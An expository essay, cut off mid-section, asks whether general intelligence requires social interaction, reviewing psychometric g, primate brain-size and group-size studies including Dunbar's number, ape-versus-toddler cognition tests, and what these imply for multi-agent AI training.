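# Is social interaction necessary for general intelligence, and what that means for training AI agents together

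## What it would mean for intelligence to need other minds

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated kinds of tasks, including new ones. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over whether anyone could have it without the company of others. Some biologists hold that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with living in groups, and some psychologists hold that children become intelligent mainly by learning from the people around them. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers conclude that if company made humans intelligent, AI agents (programs that act and learn from the results) should train together too. Others are wary, because agents that succeed only by outdoing one another could develop motives nobody intended.

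So there are two disputes, one over capability (what a system can do) and one over values (what it aims at), and settling one would not settle the other. Social training could be unnecessary for capability and still be the best available way to teach cooperation. It could also be necessary for capability but dangerous.

### General intelligence in people, animals and machines

The oldest technical use of "general intelligence" comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold and summarize it with a single statistical factor, *g*. In humans, *g* typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in test performance, according to Burkart, Schubiger and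 van Schaik (2017) in *The evolution of general intelligence*. General intelligence in this sense describes how abilities correlate, so a long list of abilities is not enough to show it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cautions that the correlations are well established but do not by themselves show that a single mental capacity causes them. They could also arise because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or because skills strengthen one another as a child grows.

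Researchers who study animals define general intelligence more loosely, as an animal's ability to acquire new knowledge from its surroundings, use it in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and solve new problems. They borrow the statistics too, writing *g* for differences between individuals of one species and *G* for differences between species. Burkart and colleagues cite a comparison of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory test, in which a single *G* factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Results for individual animals are less consistent. An analysis of 23 great apes found no *g*, though a sample that small could easily miss it. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object to the whole approach, arguing that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and cannot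 support conclusions about how minds evolved. That is a fair warning about *G* taken by itself, but Burkart and colleagues have some outside support for it, since species that score high on *G* also score high on separate tests of self-control.

AI researchers tend to emphasize breadth when they define intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, from mathematics to long-term memory. Two OpenAI models that are now out of date, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57%. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, is only one of five parts of one of the ten abilities, so a system could fail it completely and still come close to a full score.

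Psychometric methods also work on machines, up to a point. Krakauer analyzed 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as if they were people taking a set of tests, and found that scores on eight benchmarks all correlated positively with one another. For the 19 models with complete results on a core set of five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in humans. Krakauer acknowledges that this is partly an artifact, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which raises every correlation.

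A deeper problem with using *g* to ask whether a solitary mind could be intelligent is that the factor describes a population, so it can't be computed for a single person or machine. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) offers a measure that works for individuals. It plots the share of problems an agent solves, ψ(*h*), against their difficulty, *h*. Capability is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(*h*)d*h*. Generality is high when the curve stays near the top and then drops steeply, which means that the agent solves almost everything up to some difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. In the paper's example, two agents both average 62.5%, but one counts as more general because it reliably solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones. The other is erratic at every difficulty and fails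 every problem of one type.

### Three ways to need company

The word "necessary" is at least as ambiguous as "intelligence". Evolutionary necessity is the claim that a species could not have evolved the capacity without social life. Similarly, flowers evolved bright petals because insects visited them, yet a flower in a sealed greenhouse opens without them. Developmental necessity is the claim that each individual needs others to acquire the capacity during its lifetime. A toddler learns Portuguese only if people speak it around her, but years later she can write a diary in it alone. Operational necessity is the claim that reasoning well requires other minds at the time. A writer who misses her own typing errors, however often she checks the page, needs a friend to proofread it.

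These claims are easy to confuse. Burkart and colleagues separate two of them, noting that theories of human development have long stressed what a child gets from others, while the idea that social learning also drove the evolution of intelligence has had much less attention. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto from the AI company DeepMind, makes the operational claim most strongly. It credits symphonies and moon landings to groups rather than individuals, and treats communities and civilizations as the truly intelligent units. Some achievements, such as reaching the moon, do require a group. But if only groups count as intelligent, then intelligence needs many minds by definition, and no experiment on a single agent could count against the claim. It remains an open question what one person or one AI system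 could do.

"Other minds" is also ambiguous, because people can learn from someone without interacting with them. A cook whose grandmother teaches her is corrected when she burns the onions. If she learns from her grandmother's recipe book instead, she gets the same knowledge but no response to her mistakes. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because language models first learn from an enormous amount of text written by people, and that text does not respond to anything the model does.

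In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish learning from a fixed body of data, learning from data that an agent generates by its own actions, and learning in a world that other agents keep changing. They argue that fixed data limits what a system can learn. For example, they say a system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped give rise to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. Even if so, a lone physicist could run the experiment. The example therefore supports the need for new data, but their further claim that other agents are the best source of it is a separate, empirical question.

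### Large brains and social thoughts

Four explanations of large brains recur in the biological literature. The social brain hypothesis is that primates evolved large brains mainly to handle the demands of living in complex groups. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans differ from other apes mainly in early skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that their other abilities build on these skills. The ecological intelligence hypothesis is that large brains evolved mainly for finding and extracting food. The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that natural selection favored flexible thinking directly, because it helps animals survive in new or unpredictable conditions.

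Burkart and colleagues favor a broad version of the cultural explanation that covers other animals too. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and slows an animal's growth, so they argue that a bigger brain has to provide enough useful skills to outweigh these drawbacks. This is easier for an animal that can learn from its elders, because it gets more skill from the same tissue than one that must discover everything alone and may never make the discoveries. They grant that the cognitive buffer hypothesis has supporting evidence, such as the finding that large-brained birds more often succeed in colonizing new places, but they think it doesn't explain why so many species stayed small-brained.

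Some thinkers have gone further and held that thought itself is social. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1931), in *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions*, claimed that every higher mental function appears twice, first between people and then within the child. A baby reaches for something too far away, the mother takes the failed grasp for pointing and helps, and the baby uses the movement as a gesture only after that. Vygotsky thought private reflection grows out of arguments with other children in the same way. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead held that people come to have a self by taking the attitude of others toward their own conduct, so that thinking is an inner conversation. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the most radical claim, that a Robinson Crusoe who had spent his entire life alone would have no thoughts at all. He argued that nothing would settle whether such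 a creature was responding to, say, a tree or the light reaching its eyes until a second creature reacted to both the same object and the first one's reactions. Davidson called this triangulation. He also argued that thought needs the concept of objectivity, which in turn requires communication with at least one other speaker. Briscoe (2007) examines this argument in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*. Montminy replies in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be capable of triangulation, a capacity that a lifelong castaway might have without ever having used it.

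Vygotsky also used "social" so broadly that it covers everything cultural, including signs and tools that a person finds ready-made. A language model trained on books has had a social education in this sense, but not in the sense that the cook corrected at the stove has.

### How agents learn, alone and together

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number its designers define, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play* that most textbooks present reinforcement learning with a single agent, finding a path or planning a robot's movements.

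A single agent in a small, unchanging world soon runs out of things to learn. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. Without an opponent, the task is to surround as much of a 19-by-19 grid as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and an agent that finds it has nothing more to discover. Adding a player who answers each black stone with a white one produces a game that has occupied people for millennia.

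An agent that learns by competing needs an opponent near its own level. A beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never get a reward to learn from. Self-play provides a suitable opponent by pitting the agent against current or earlier copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo trained partly this way before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Self-play can fail when an agent loses the ability to beat its older versions and cycles through the same strategies without improving, as players of rock-paper-scissors might, so developers usually keep a varied set of old copies for it to play against.

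Self-play is one form of multi-agent training, meaning any training in which an agent's experience depends on other agents that act, and often learn, in the same environment. As the agents adapt to one another, they can create a sequence of new challenges that no designer wrote, called an autocurriculum. Self-play also shows that an agent's company may be only copies of itself, so a developer who starts with one program can make all the opponents it needs.

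Training in a population means training many agents that meet, compete or are selected against one another. The phrase is easy to confuse with population-based training (PBT), an algorithm that trains, say, thirty models side by side with different settings, such as how large a correction each model makes after a mistake. From time to time, PBT replaces the worst models with copies of the best and varies the settings slightly. The models need not interact, so what one model does need not change the task for the others. Developers can combine the two methods, but a worry about agents learning to exploit one another applies to PBT only if the models interact.

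### What a single case can prove

If humans became intelligent through group life, then group life can lead to intelligence, but it does not follow that group life is the only way. The title of the paper by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues refers to "a social path", which leaves room for others.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that intelligence strictly requires other minds, but clear counterexamples are hard to find. The intelligence has to be general, which rules out a program that only plays superb chess, and the social input has to be absent in the sense under dispute. A language model trained only on text could be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs interaction, but not to the claim that it needs something to learn from others, since people wrote the text. The counterexample also has to match the kind of necessity claimed. A clever animal whose ancestors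 lived alone is evidence against the evolutionary claim, but leaves open whether a human child could become intelligent without company. Even if some minds become intelligent without social life, it may still make intelligence more likely or easier to reach.

A claim about evolution does not automatically apply to machines. In Burkart and colleagues' account, social learning matters because it helps a large brain provide enough benefit in each generation to outweigh the burden of growing and maintaining it. An AI company pays for computing power with money and can train a system for months before it is useful, so the obstacle that social learning helped animals overcome may not exist for machines. Anyone who thinks AI needs company has to identify another obstacle that company would help machines overcome, and the main candidate is the shortage of new challenges in solitary training. Likewise,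 a machine that reached general intelligence alone would be very weak evidence about why primates evolved large brains.

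## Brain size and group size across primate species

Most evidence about why primates evolved large brains comes from comparing living species. If the demands of group life made brains grow, species in larger or more complicated groups should have larger brains, or at least larger versions of the brain regions used in social life. Biologists have looked for this pattern for more than thirty years and found it in some studies but not others. Much of the disagreement comes from which part of the brain they measured and which other variables they included in the analysis.

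### From lemurs to Dunbar's number

The idea that social life shaped primate intelligence came before the data comparing brain size with group size. In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly reported that wild lemurs in Madagascar lived in groups much like those of monkeys but were far less clever with objects. Jolly inferred that complex social life probably came first in primate evolution and that intelligence developed within it. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes do so well on laboratory puzzles when finding food in a forest seems to take so little ingenuity. Humphrey proposed that an ape's hardest problems come from dealing with other apes, who have their own plans and change them in response to what it does. In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected related work in *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a book that stressed deception and shifting alliances.

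In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared group size with the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, memory and planning. He divided the volume of the neocortex by the volume of the rest of the brain to get a "neocortex ratio". Primates with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, but the ratio showed no such relationship with the ecological variables in the study. Dunbar proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of at once.

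A year later Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, restated the equation and applied it to people. It came from 36 genera (a genus is a set of closely related species) and accounted for 76% of the variation in their average group sizes:

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

A human brain of 1,251.8 cubic centimeters contains 1,006.5 of neocortex and 245.3 of everything else, a ratio of about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying that by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.17, and 10 raised to that power is about 148. This is "Dunbar's number", usually rounded to 150. Because the exponent is large, overestimating the ratio by 10% would raise the predicted group size by 38%. The human ratio is higher than any other primate's, so the prediction extrapolates beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged this and gave 95% confidence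 limits of 100 to 231. Other measures of neocortex size led to predictions between 108 and 249.

Dunbar then looked for human groups of the predicted size. Hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers lived in groups at three levels: camps of 30 to 50 people, tribes of 500 to 2,500, and villages or clans in between. In the nine societies with accurate counts for the middle level, it averaged 148.4 people, strikingly close to the prediction. However, the theory had not specified the middle level in advance, and Dunbar said openly that the test was whether groups of the predicted size existed at all. With three levels to choose from and such wide limits on the prediction, a match was not very unlikely.

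### Controlling for body size and ancestry

A gorilla has a bigger brain than a marmoset partly because it has a much bigger body. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, found that body weight alone accounted for 94% of the variation in brain size across the 40 primate species they studied. In their data, brains were about 59% larger for each doubling of body weight. A researcher who ignored body weight could easily attribute its effect to group size. Most studies therefore include body weight in the regression and test whether group size explains any of the remaining variation in brain size, which is usually called relative brain size.

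Shared ancestry causes a different problem. Suppose ten species of macaque all have fairly large brains and live in fairly large groups. They may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case an ordinary regression counts a single evolutionary event ten times. The standard remedy is phylogenetic generalized least squares (PGLS). Ordinary regression chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals (each species' distance from the line) and treats those residuals as independent. PGLS instead minimizes *e*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*e*, where *e* is the list of residuals and *V* is a table of how similar each pair of species should be, given how much evolutionary history they share. On a family tree 73 million years deep, two monkey species that split 2 million years ago share 71 million years of history. Their residuals should then correlate at about 0.97, so the second species adds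 very little information to the first.

Most versions also estimate a multiplier, λ, for the expected similarities between species. At λ = 0, relatedness has no effect and the method reduces to ordinary regression. At λ = 1, the residuals are as similar as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches of the tree. In Wartel and colleagues' best models λ was 1, which suggests that ordinary regression would have made their results look much more certain than was justified.

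### Diet or company

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, applied both controls to an unusually large sample. Their summary for the public, *Food for thought* in TheScienceBreaker, notes that most older studies had included fewer than 50 species, while theirs had over 140. DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that the project began with two contradictory findings. One earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another had found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both results were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, but neither can be strong evidence for it if the other would also have counted in its favor.

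In the larger sample, neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size once the team had accounted for body size, diet and ancestry. Fruit eaters did have larger brains than leaf eaters, and DeCasien offers two explanations. Fruit grows in scattered patches, ripens at particular times and often has a tough skin, so eating it may take more intelligence than eating leaves. Fruit is also richer in energy, so it may simply provide enough to sustain a large brain. The ecological intelligence hypothesis depends on the first explanation, since the second is compatible with almost any view about what the brain is for.

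Two years later, Wartel and colleagues showed that all such conclusions are fragile. They took six commonly used predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the age at which females mature, life span, the rate at which observers report new behavior (innovation), and the percentage of fruit in the diet. They ran a phylogenetic regression on every combination of the six, always including body weight. This gave 2⁶ − 1 = 63 models for total brain size and 63 for neocortex size, with each predictor appearing in 32 models of each set. The table shows how often five of the predictors were statistically significant, meaning that a relationship at least that strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

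| Predictor | Significant for total brain size | Significant for neocortex size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of females in group | 4 of 32 models | 32 of 32 models |
| Fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Life span | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Age at female maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The number of males was significant in at most two models for either outcome. A researcher studying total brain size would therefore usually have concluded that diet matters and social life does not, while one studying the neocortex would have concluded the opposite. Wartel and colleagues also reran DeCasien's analysis with different data. When they updated the figures for diet and group size, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they kept DeCasien's figures but used other brain measurements, group size became significant and diet did not. They concluded that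 the data give no reason to single out any one of these hypotheses as the main explanation.

The result for females and the neocortex deserves more attention than that conclusion gives it. It was statistically significant in every model that tested it, with a *p*-value no higher than 0.015. In the model that best balanced fit against simplicity, doubling the number of females was associated with a neocortex about 18% larger, compared with about 8% for the whole brain. Wartel and colleagues, who are skeptical of the social brain hypothesis, urge caution because biologists have tested so many variables on the same few brains that some are bound to look significant by luck. That worry is reasonable, and the 32 models don't address it because they all use the same 40 species. Still, this result is the best evidence for the hypothesis in their paper.

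Dunbar's number fared much worse. With updated data and a correction for ancestry, the prediction for humans fell from about 150 to 22, with a 95% interval of 0.000001 to 309,856,548 people. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the analysis with more species and several methods in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*. Their main estimates ranged from 16 to 109, with intervals that were narrower but still too wide to be useful, such as 4 to 292 for the model they considered best. Dunbar's original interval of 100 to 231 appears to cover only the uncertainty in the position of the regression line. A prediction for a single species must also account for the scatter of species around that line, which is large. Lindenfors and colleagues add that the equation estimates an average group size, although people usually treat the number as an upper limit. The Swedish Tax Authority, for example,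 reorganized its offices to keep each one under 150 people. These results don't refute the social brain hypothesis, because neocortex size could rise with group size across monkeys and apes even if the trend cannot be extended to humans.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, argue that standard PGLS implicitly assumes a species adapts instantly to a new way of life. A monkey whose ancestors switched to eating leaves a million years ago may still have a brain the size of a fruit eater's. They used a model in which brain size moves gradually toward a target set by the species' current way of life, and estimated the speed from the data. Across 128 species, diet and mating system together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Eating leaves was associated with smaller brains,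 and some complex mating systems with larger ones. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives.

That combination makes sense if group size is a poor measure of social complexity. Wildebeest live in enormous herds without needing to know one another, while a small troop of monkeys may have many alliances and grudges. But mating system is also only a rough measure, and its apparent effect depended on diet. Brains grew fastest in monkeys and apes that lived in harems and did not eat mainly leaves. Yet when Grabowski and colleagues considered mating system alone, a switch from promiscuous mating to harems appeared to slow brain growth.

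### Dunbar's replies

Dunbar's most important reply concerns the control for body size, which the critics regard as standard practice. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argue that this control changes the question. In their view, absolute brain size, or the size of the neocortex, indicates how much information an animal can process, and an elephant's weight does not make it less able to think. Relative brain size indicates whether an animal has more brain than is normal for its weight, which depends on how much energy it has available for brain growth. Diet should therefore predict relative brain size, because it supplies that energy, and the critics have mistaken a constraint on brain size for a cause of it. This distinction predates DeCasien's critique. Dunbar (1998) had already described brain growth as limited by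 the energy a mother can spare for her fetus, and had cited the larger brains of fruit eaters as evidence.

Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 published studies and found roughly the pattern they expected. Social measures were associated with neocortex ratio in six out of six analyses and with absolute brain size in three out of four, but with relative brain size in only seven out of fifteen. A leaf-based diet was associated with small relative brain size in six out of seven. These results are not fully independent, because many of the studies reused the same measurements of the same brains. Researchers are also less likely to report null results fully.

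Shultz and Dunbar also ran a path analysis, which tries to work out from correlations which variables directly predict which others. They took each variable in turn and searched for the combination of the others that best predicted it. Body size, group size and a fruit diet all helped to predict the size of the whole brain. When they analysed the neocortex separately, group size and the size of the rest of the brain best predicted its size, while a fruit diet went with a smaller neocortex and a larger rest of the brain. That is close to the pattern in Wartel and colleagues' table, although the two teams drew very different conclusions from it. A path analysis of living species cannot show which change came first, so for that they rely on evolutionary history: stable foraging groups appeared early, when primates became active by day, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden foods are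 recent and confined to a few lineages.

Two further replies concern how to fit a line to the data. Ordinary regression assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis is measured without error, and any error makes the line too flat. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, whose slope equals the ordinary slope divided by the correlation between the two variables. Dunbar also holds that primates fall into separate "grades", groups of species with parallel lines at different heights, so that a single line through all of them is misleadingly flat. Kudo and Dunbar, in *Neocortex size and social network size in primates*, reported as many as four grades when they compared neocortex size with grooming clique size.

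Dunbar (2026) brings these arguments together in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, published in PLOS One in July. Dunbar compares 31 pairs of living species to test whether the larger species in each pair has the brain size expected for its body. Its brain tends to be smaller than expected in pairs that separated recently, but in older pairs of monkeys and apes it has caught up and often exceeds the expected size. Relatively larger brains were associated with larger groups (a correlation of 0.61) and more fruit in the diet (0.42). They were also associated with differences in time spent on the ground, which Dunbar uses as a proxy for danger from predators. Dunbar argues that primates moving into dangerous habitats needed larger groups for protection, larger groups required larger brains, and larger brains required richer food. Dunbar sees the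 same sequence in human ancestors, whose brains began to grow steeply about 2.5 million years ago as they moved into open country, with meat rather than fruit as the richer food.

The account is plausible and accommodates both sides' findings, but the statistics behind it are weaker than Dunbar suggests. Dividing a slope by the correlation steepens it most when the relationship is weak. In one analysis of brain lag, the correlation was only 0.10 and the slope rose from 0.002 to 0.018. Dunbar takes such a jump as a sign of hidden grades, but a correlation of 0.10 will make any slope ten times steeper, whatever the reason the correlation is low. The grades came from an algorithm that sorted the pairs by their distance from a sloping line. Even random points sorted that way will tend to fall into neat bands parallel to the line, so the very high correlations within each band (0.93 on average)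 are little evidence that the grades are real. The causal order rests on a test of six possible sequences. Only the one from group size to brain size to body size was significant (*p* = 0.028), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The plain correlation between brain size and group size does not depend on any of these steps and is the paper's strongest evidence.

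### An energy budget for the human brain

Correlations among living species will probably never settle whether groups made brains grow or larger brains made larger groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get at causes by building a model of how a brain earns its keep. In the model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body at each age. Her brain costs energy but lets her learn and remember skills, and skills let her obtain more energy. How much she obtains depends on the challenges she faces, which come in four types:

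- ecological, in which she works alone against nature
- cooperative, in which she and a partner work together against nature
- competition between individuals, in which she tries to take energy from one other person
- competition between groups, in which she and a partner compete with another pair

González-Forero and Gardner modeled how growth would evolve under many mixtures of these challenges, using measurements of the brain's metabolic costs in real people. The mixture that best reproduced the brain and body size of modern human adults was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with essentially no competition between individuals. The predicted brain weighed 1.28 kilograms, compared with 1.31 in reality.

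In the model, adding cooperative challenges made brains smaller, so the percentages do not mean that social life accounts for 40% of the human brain. Brains use a lot of energy, and an individual with a skilled partner can benefit from the partner's skills and put less energy into her own. González-Forero and Gardner point to naked mole rats, which are the most cooperative breeders among mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size. Competition did not reliably enlarge brains either. It could set off an arms race, as supporters of the social brain hypothesis expect. But once every rival had a large brain, getting energy often became so hard that a large brain was no longer an advantage, and evolution favored reproducing early. Where competition between individuals did enlarge the brain, it produced a bigger brain and a smaller body than humans have.

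González-Forero and Gardner's model is the most direct challenge to the idea that social pressure made humans intelligent, but the challenge depends on how they define "social". In the model, a partner is someone to get energy with. The model leaves out remembering who is related to whom and keeping quarrels from splitting the group, which Dunbar thinks large brains evolved to handle, so it can't show that these were unimportant. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an illustrative starting point.

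The model also allows a role for other people. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when young people kept benefiting from additional skill over a long period of learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible by giving the young many skills to learn from others, especially if those skills accumulated over generations. If they are right, the challenges that enlarged the human brain were mostly ecological, but such a large brain was worth having only because people could learn from their society.

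### From brain size to intelligence

The evidence so far concerns brain size, which is an imperfect measure of intelligence, as an experiment with lemurs shows. Evan MacLean and colleagues tested whether lemurs would steal food from a person who was facing the plate, had their back to it, or sat in front of it blindfolded. Species from large groups did better than species from small ones although their brains were the same size, according to Scientific American's *Big Social Group Makes Lemurs Cannier*. Duke Today (2013) reported that few of the lemurs seemed to understand the blindfold. The result supports a link between group life and social skill, and suggests that comparisons of brain size can miss it. But group size predicted "Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition", as the title of MacLean's paper puts it. Living in a large group seems to have made these lemurs better at dealing with others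 without making them more intelligent in general.

Some evidence points to a broader connection across primates. Shultz and Dunbar found that genera with larger brains in absolute terms scored higher on a general intelligence measure based on laboratory tests. The relationship disappeared when they added body size to the model, which supports their view that absolute size is the better guide to ability. However, researchers have run such tests on fewer than two dozen of about 250 primate species. A second measure, based on behavior in the wild, rose with group size, so it bears more directly on the hypothesis. But it counts reports of social learning and deception alongside tool use and innovation, so it is partly a measure of social behavior. Evans and colleagues (2026) claim that primate intelligence scaled with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat, which is more than these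 data can support.

The case for evolutionary necessity is weaker still, because even a strong correlation can have exceptions. One possible exception is the aye-aye, a lemur that finds grubs by tapping on wood and has a large brain for its body. It usually forages alone, and Dunbar (2026) assigns it a group size of one but notes that it may belong to a scattered community of about eight. The aye-aye isn't considered generally intelligent, so it is evidence only against the claim that large brains require large groups. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, in a lineage that was already social, so there is no other case to compare it with.

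Even in Dunbar's account, diet is a stricter requirement for a large brain than group living. Dunbar explains large groups as a defense against predators, which some species deal with by growing large bodies instead. But Dunbar writes that substantial brain growth was possible only for species that ate more fruit. The comparisons among primates suggest, if anything, that a large brain requires a reliable supply of energy.

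## The same tests given to toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is about children's early skill at learning from others. Comparing brain sizes is a poor test of it, because we can infer little from a brain's size about which abilities it supports. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the hypothesis by giving the same tasks to toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans.

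### Sixteen tasks

The team tested 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care center in Indonesia, and 105 children from a medium-sized German city. The children were all within two months of 2.5 years old and had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, averaging 10, and the orangutans were between 3 and 10. No subject had seen the tests before. One experimenter gave each subject all the tests, which took three to five hours spread over several days.

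The tests are called the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Ten tasks concern the physical world and are grouped into scales for space, quantities and causality. The other six are social, with scales for social learning, communication and theory of mind. In the transposition task, the experimenter hides food under one of three cups and swaps the cups around, and the subject has to pick the right one. In the noise task, food is in one of two closed cups, and the experimenter shakes one of them so that the subject can find the food by listening. In the intentions task, a person tries and fails to get into one of two cups, and the subject scores by choosing that cup. In the social learning task, the experimenter shows how to get a reward out of a tube, for example by shaking it, and the subject scores only by using the same method.

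Herrmann and colleagues compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on physical and social tasks. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, there should be an age, before reading and schooling have much effect, at which children are no better than apes with objects but already much better with people. According to *Higher social skills distinctly human* (2007), a news report on the study, the team chose children aged 2.5 because their physical skills are about the same as those of chimpanzees. A near tie on the physical tasks was therefore likely, and the informative result is how the same children did on the social tasks.

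The table shows the average percentage of correct responses.

| Scale | Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remembering where food is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| | Tracking hidden food (object permanence) | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| | Following a rotated tray | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| | Following swapped cups (transposition) | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
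| | Adding amounts | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Causality | Noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| | Spotting the bump that food makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| | Raking in food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| | Choosing a tool that works | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Understanding a look, point or marker | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| | Pointing to show where food is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
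| | Noticing whether a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Theory of mind | Following a gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| | Intentions | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Species accounted for 72% of the variation in social scores but only 14% of the variation in physical scores. Chimpanzees significantly outscored children on transposition, adding amounts, and using a stick as a rake. These results are evidence against the idea that humans start out ahead of apes by a similar margin at everything.

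### Four trials that matter a great deal

Much of the contrast between the social and physical domains comes from one task. The social score is the mean of three scales, and one of them, social learning, consists of a single task with three trials. Those three trials make up a third of the score, and they produced by far the largest difference in the study. Without them, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Species accounted for 76% of the variation in social learning, 37% in theory of mind and 17% in communication, barely more than the 14% in the physical domain.

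The tie on physical tasks also depends on a single trial, raking in food with a stick, which most chimpanzees passed and most children failed. Without it, the children would average about 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%, a lead about as large as the children's lead in communication. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that children did better on the other causality tasks and acknowledged that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. They considered it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding people and only later spread to objects, but the test battery cannot show which came first.

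Guessing also makes the gaps between children and apes look smaller on the physical tasks. It would succeed on a third or a half of trials in nine of the ten physical tasks, but in only two of the six social ones. In the noise task, guessing gives a score of 50%, so the chimpanzees' 61% is about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the children's 85% is more than two-thirds of the way. Guessing rarely succeeds in the copying task, so an ape that did not understand it would score close to zero.

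Even so, children did significantly better than the apes on five of the six social tasks. The claim that children are much like other apes in dealing with objects but very different in dealing with people is less well supported, because it depends heavily on two tasks with a total of four trials.

### Were the apes at a disadvantage?

The primatologist Frans de Waal and several colleagues objected soon after publication that the comparison was unfair, because the children dealt with members of their own species and the apes did not. The most detailed critique came a decade later. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine well-known comparisons of apes and children, including this one, and argued that every one of them mixed up species with other differences between the groups:

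- Apes sat in cages during the tests, and children did not.
- Children had spent their lives among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about, while most of the apes had not.
- Researchers mostly recruited children through advertisements, so their parents had volunteered, but tested whatever captive apes they could get.
- The procedures differed between the groups.
- In eight of the nine studies, including this one, the ages of the apes and children did not even overlap.

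Small differences in procedure can change the results of these comparisons. In another study, infants saw toys less than 2 meters away, and about half pointed from where they were. The apes saw food 6 meters away, and none gestured without first moving closer. Leavens and other researchers then put food at roughly the infants' distance from 166 chimpanzees, and about half signaled without moving closer.

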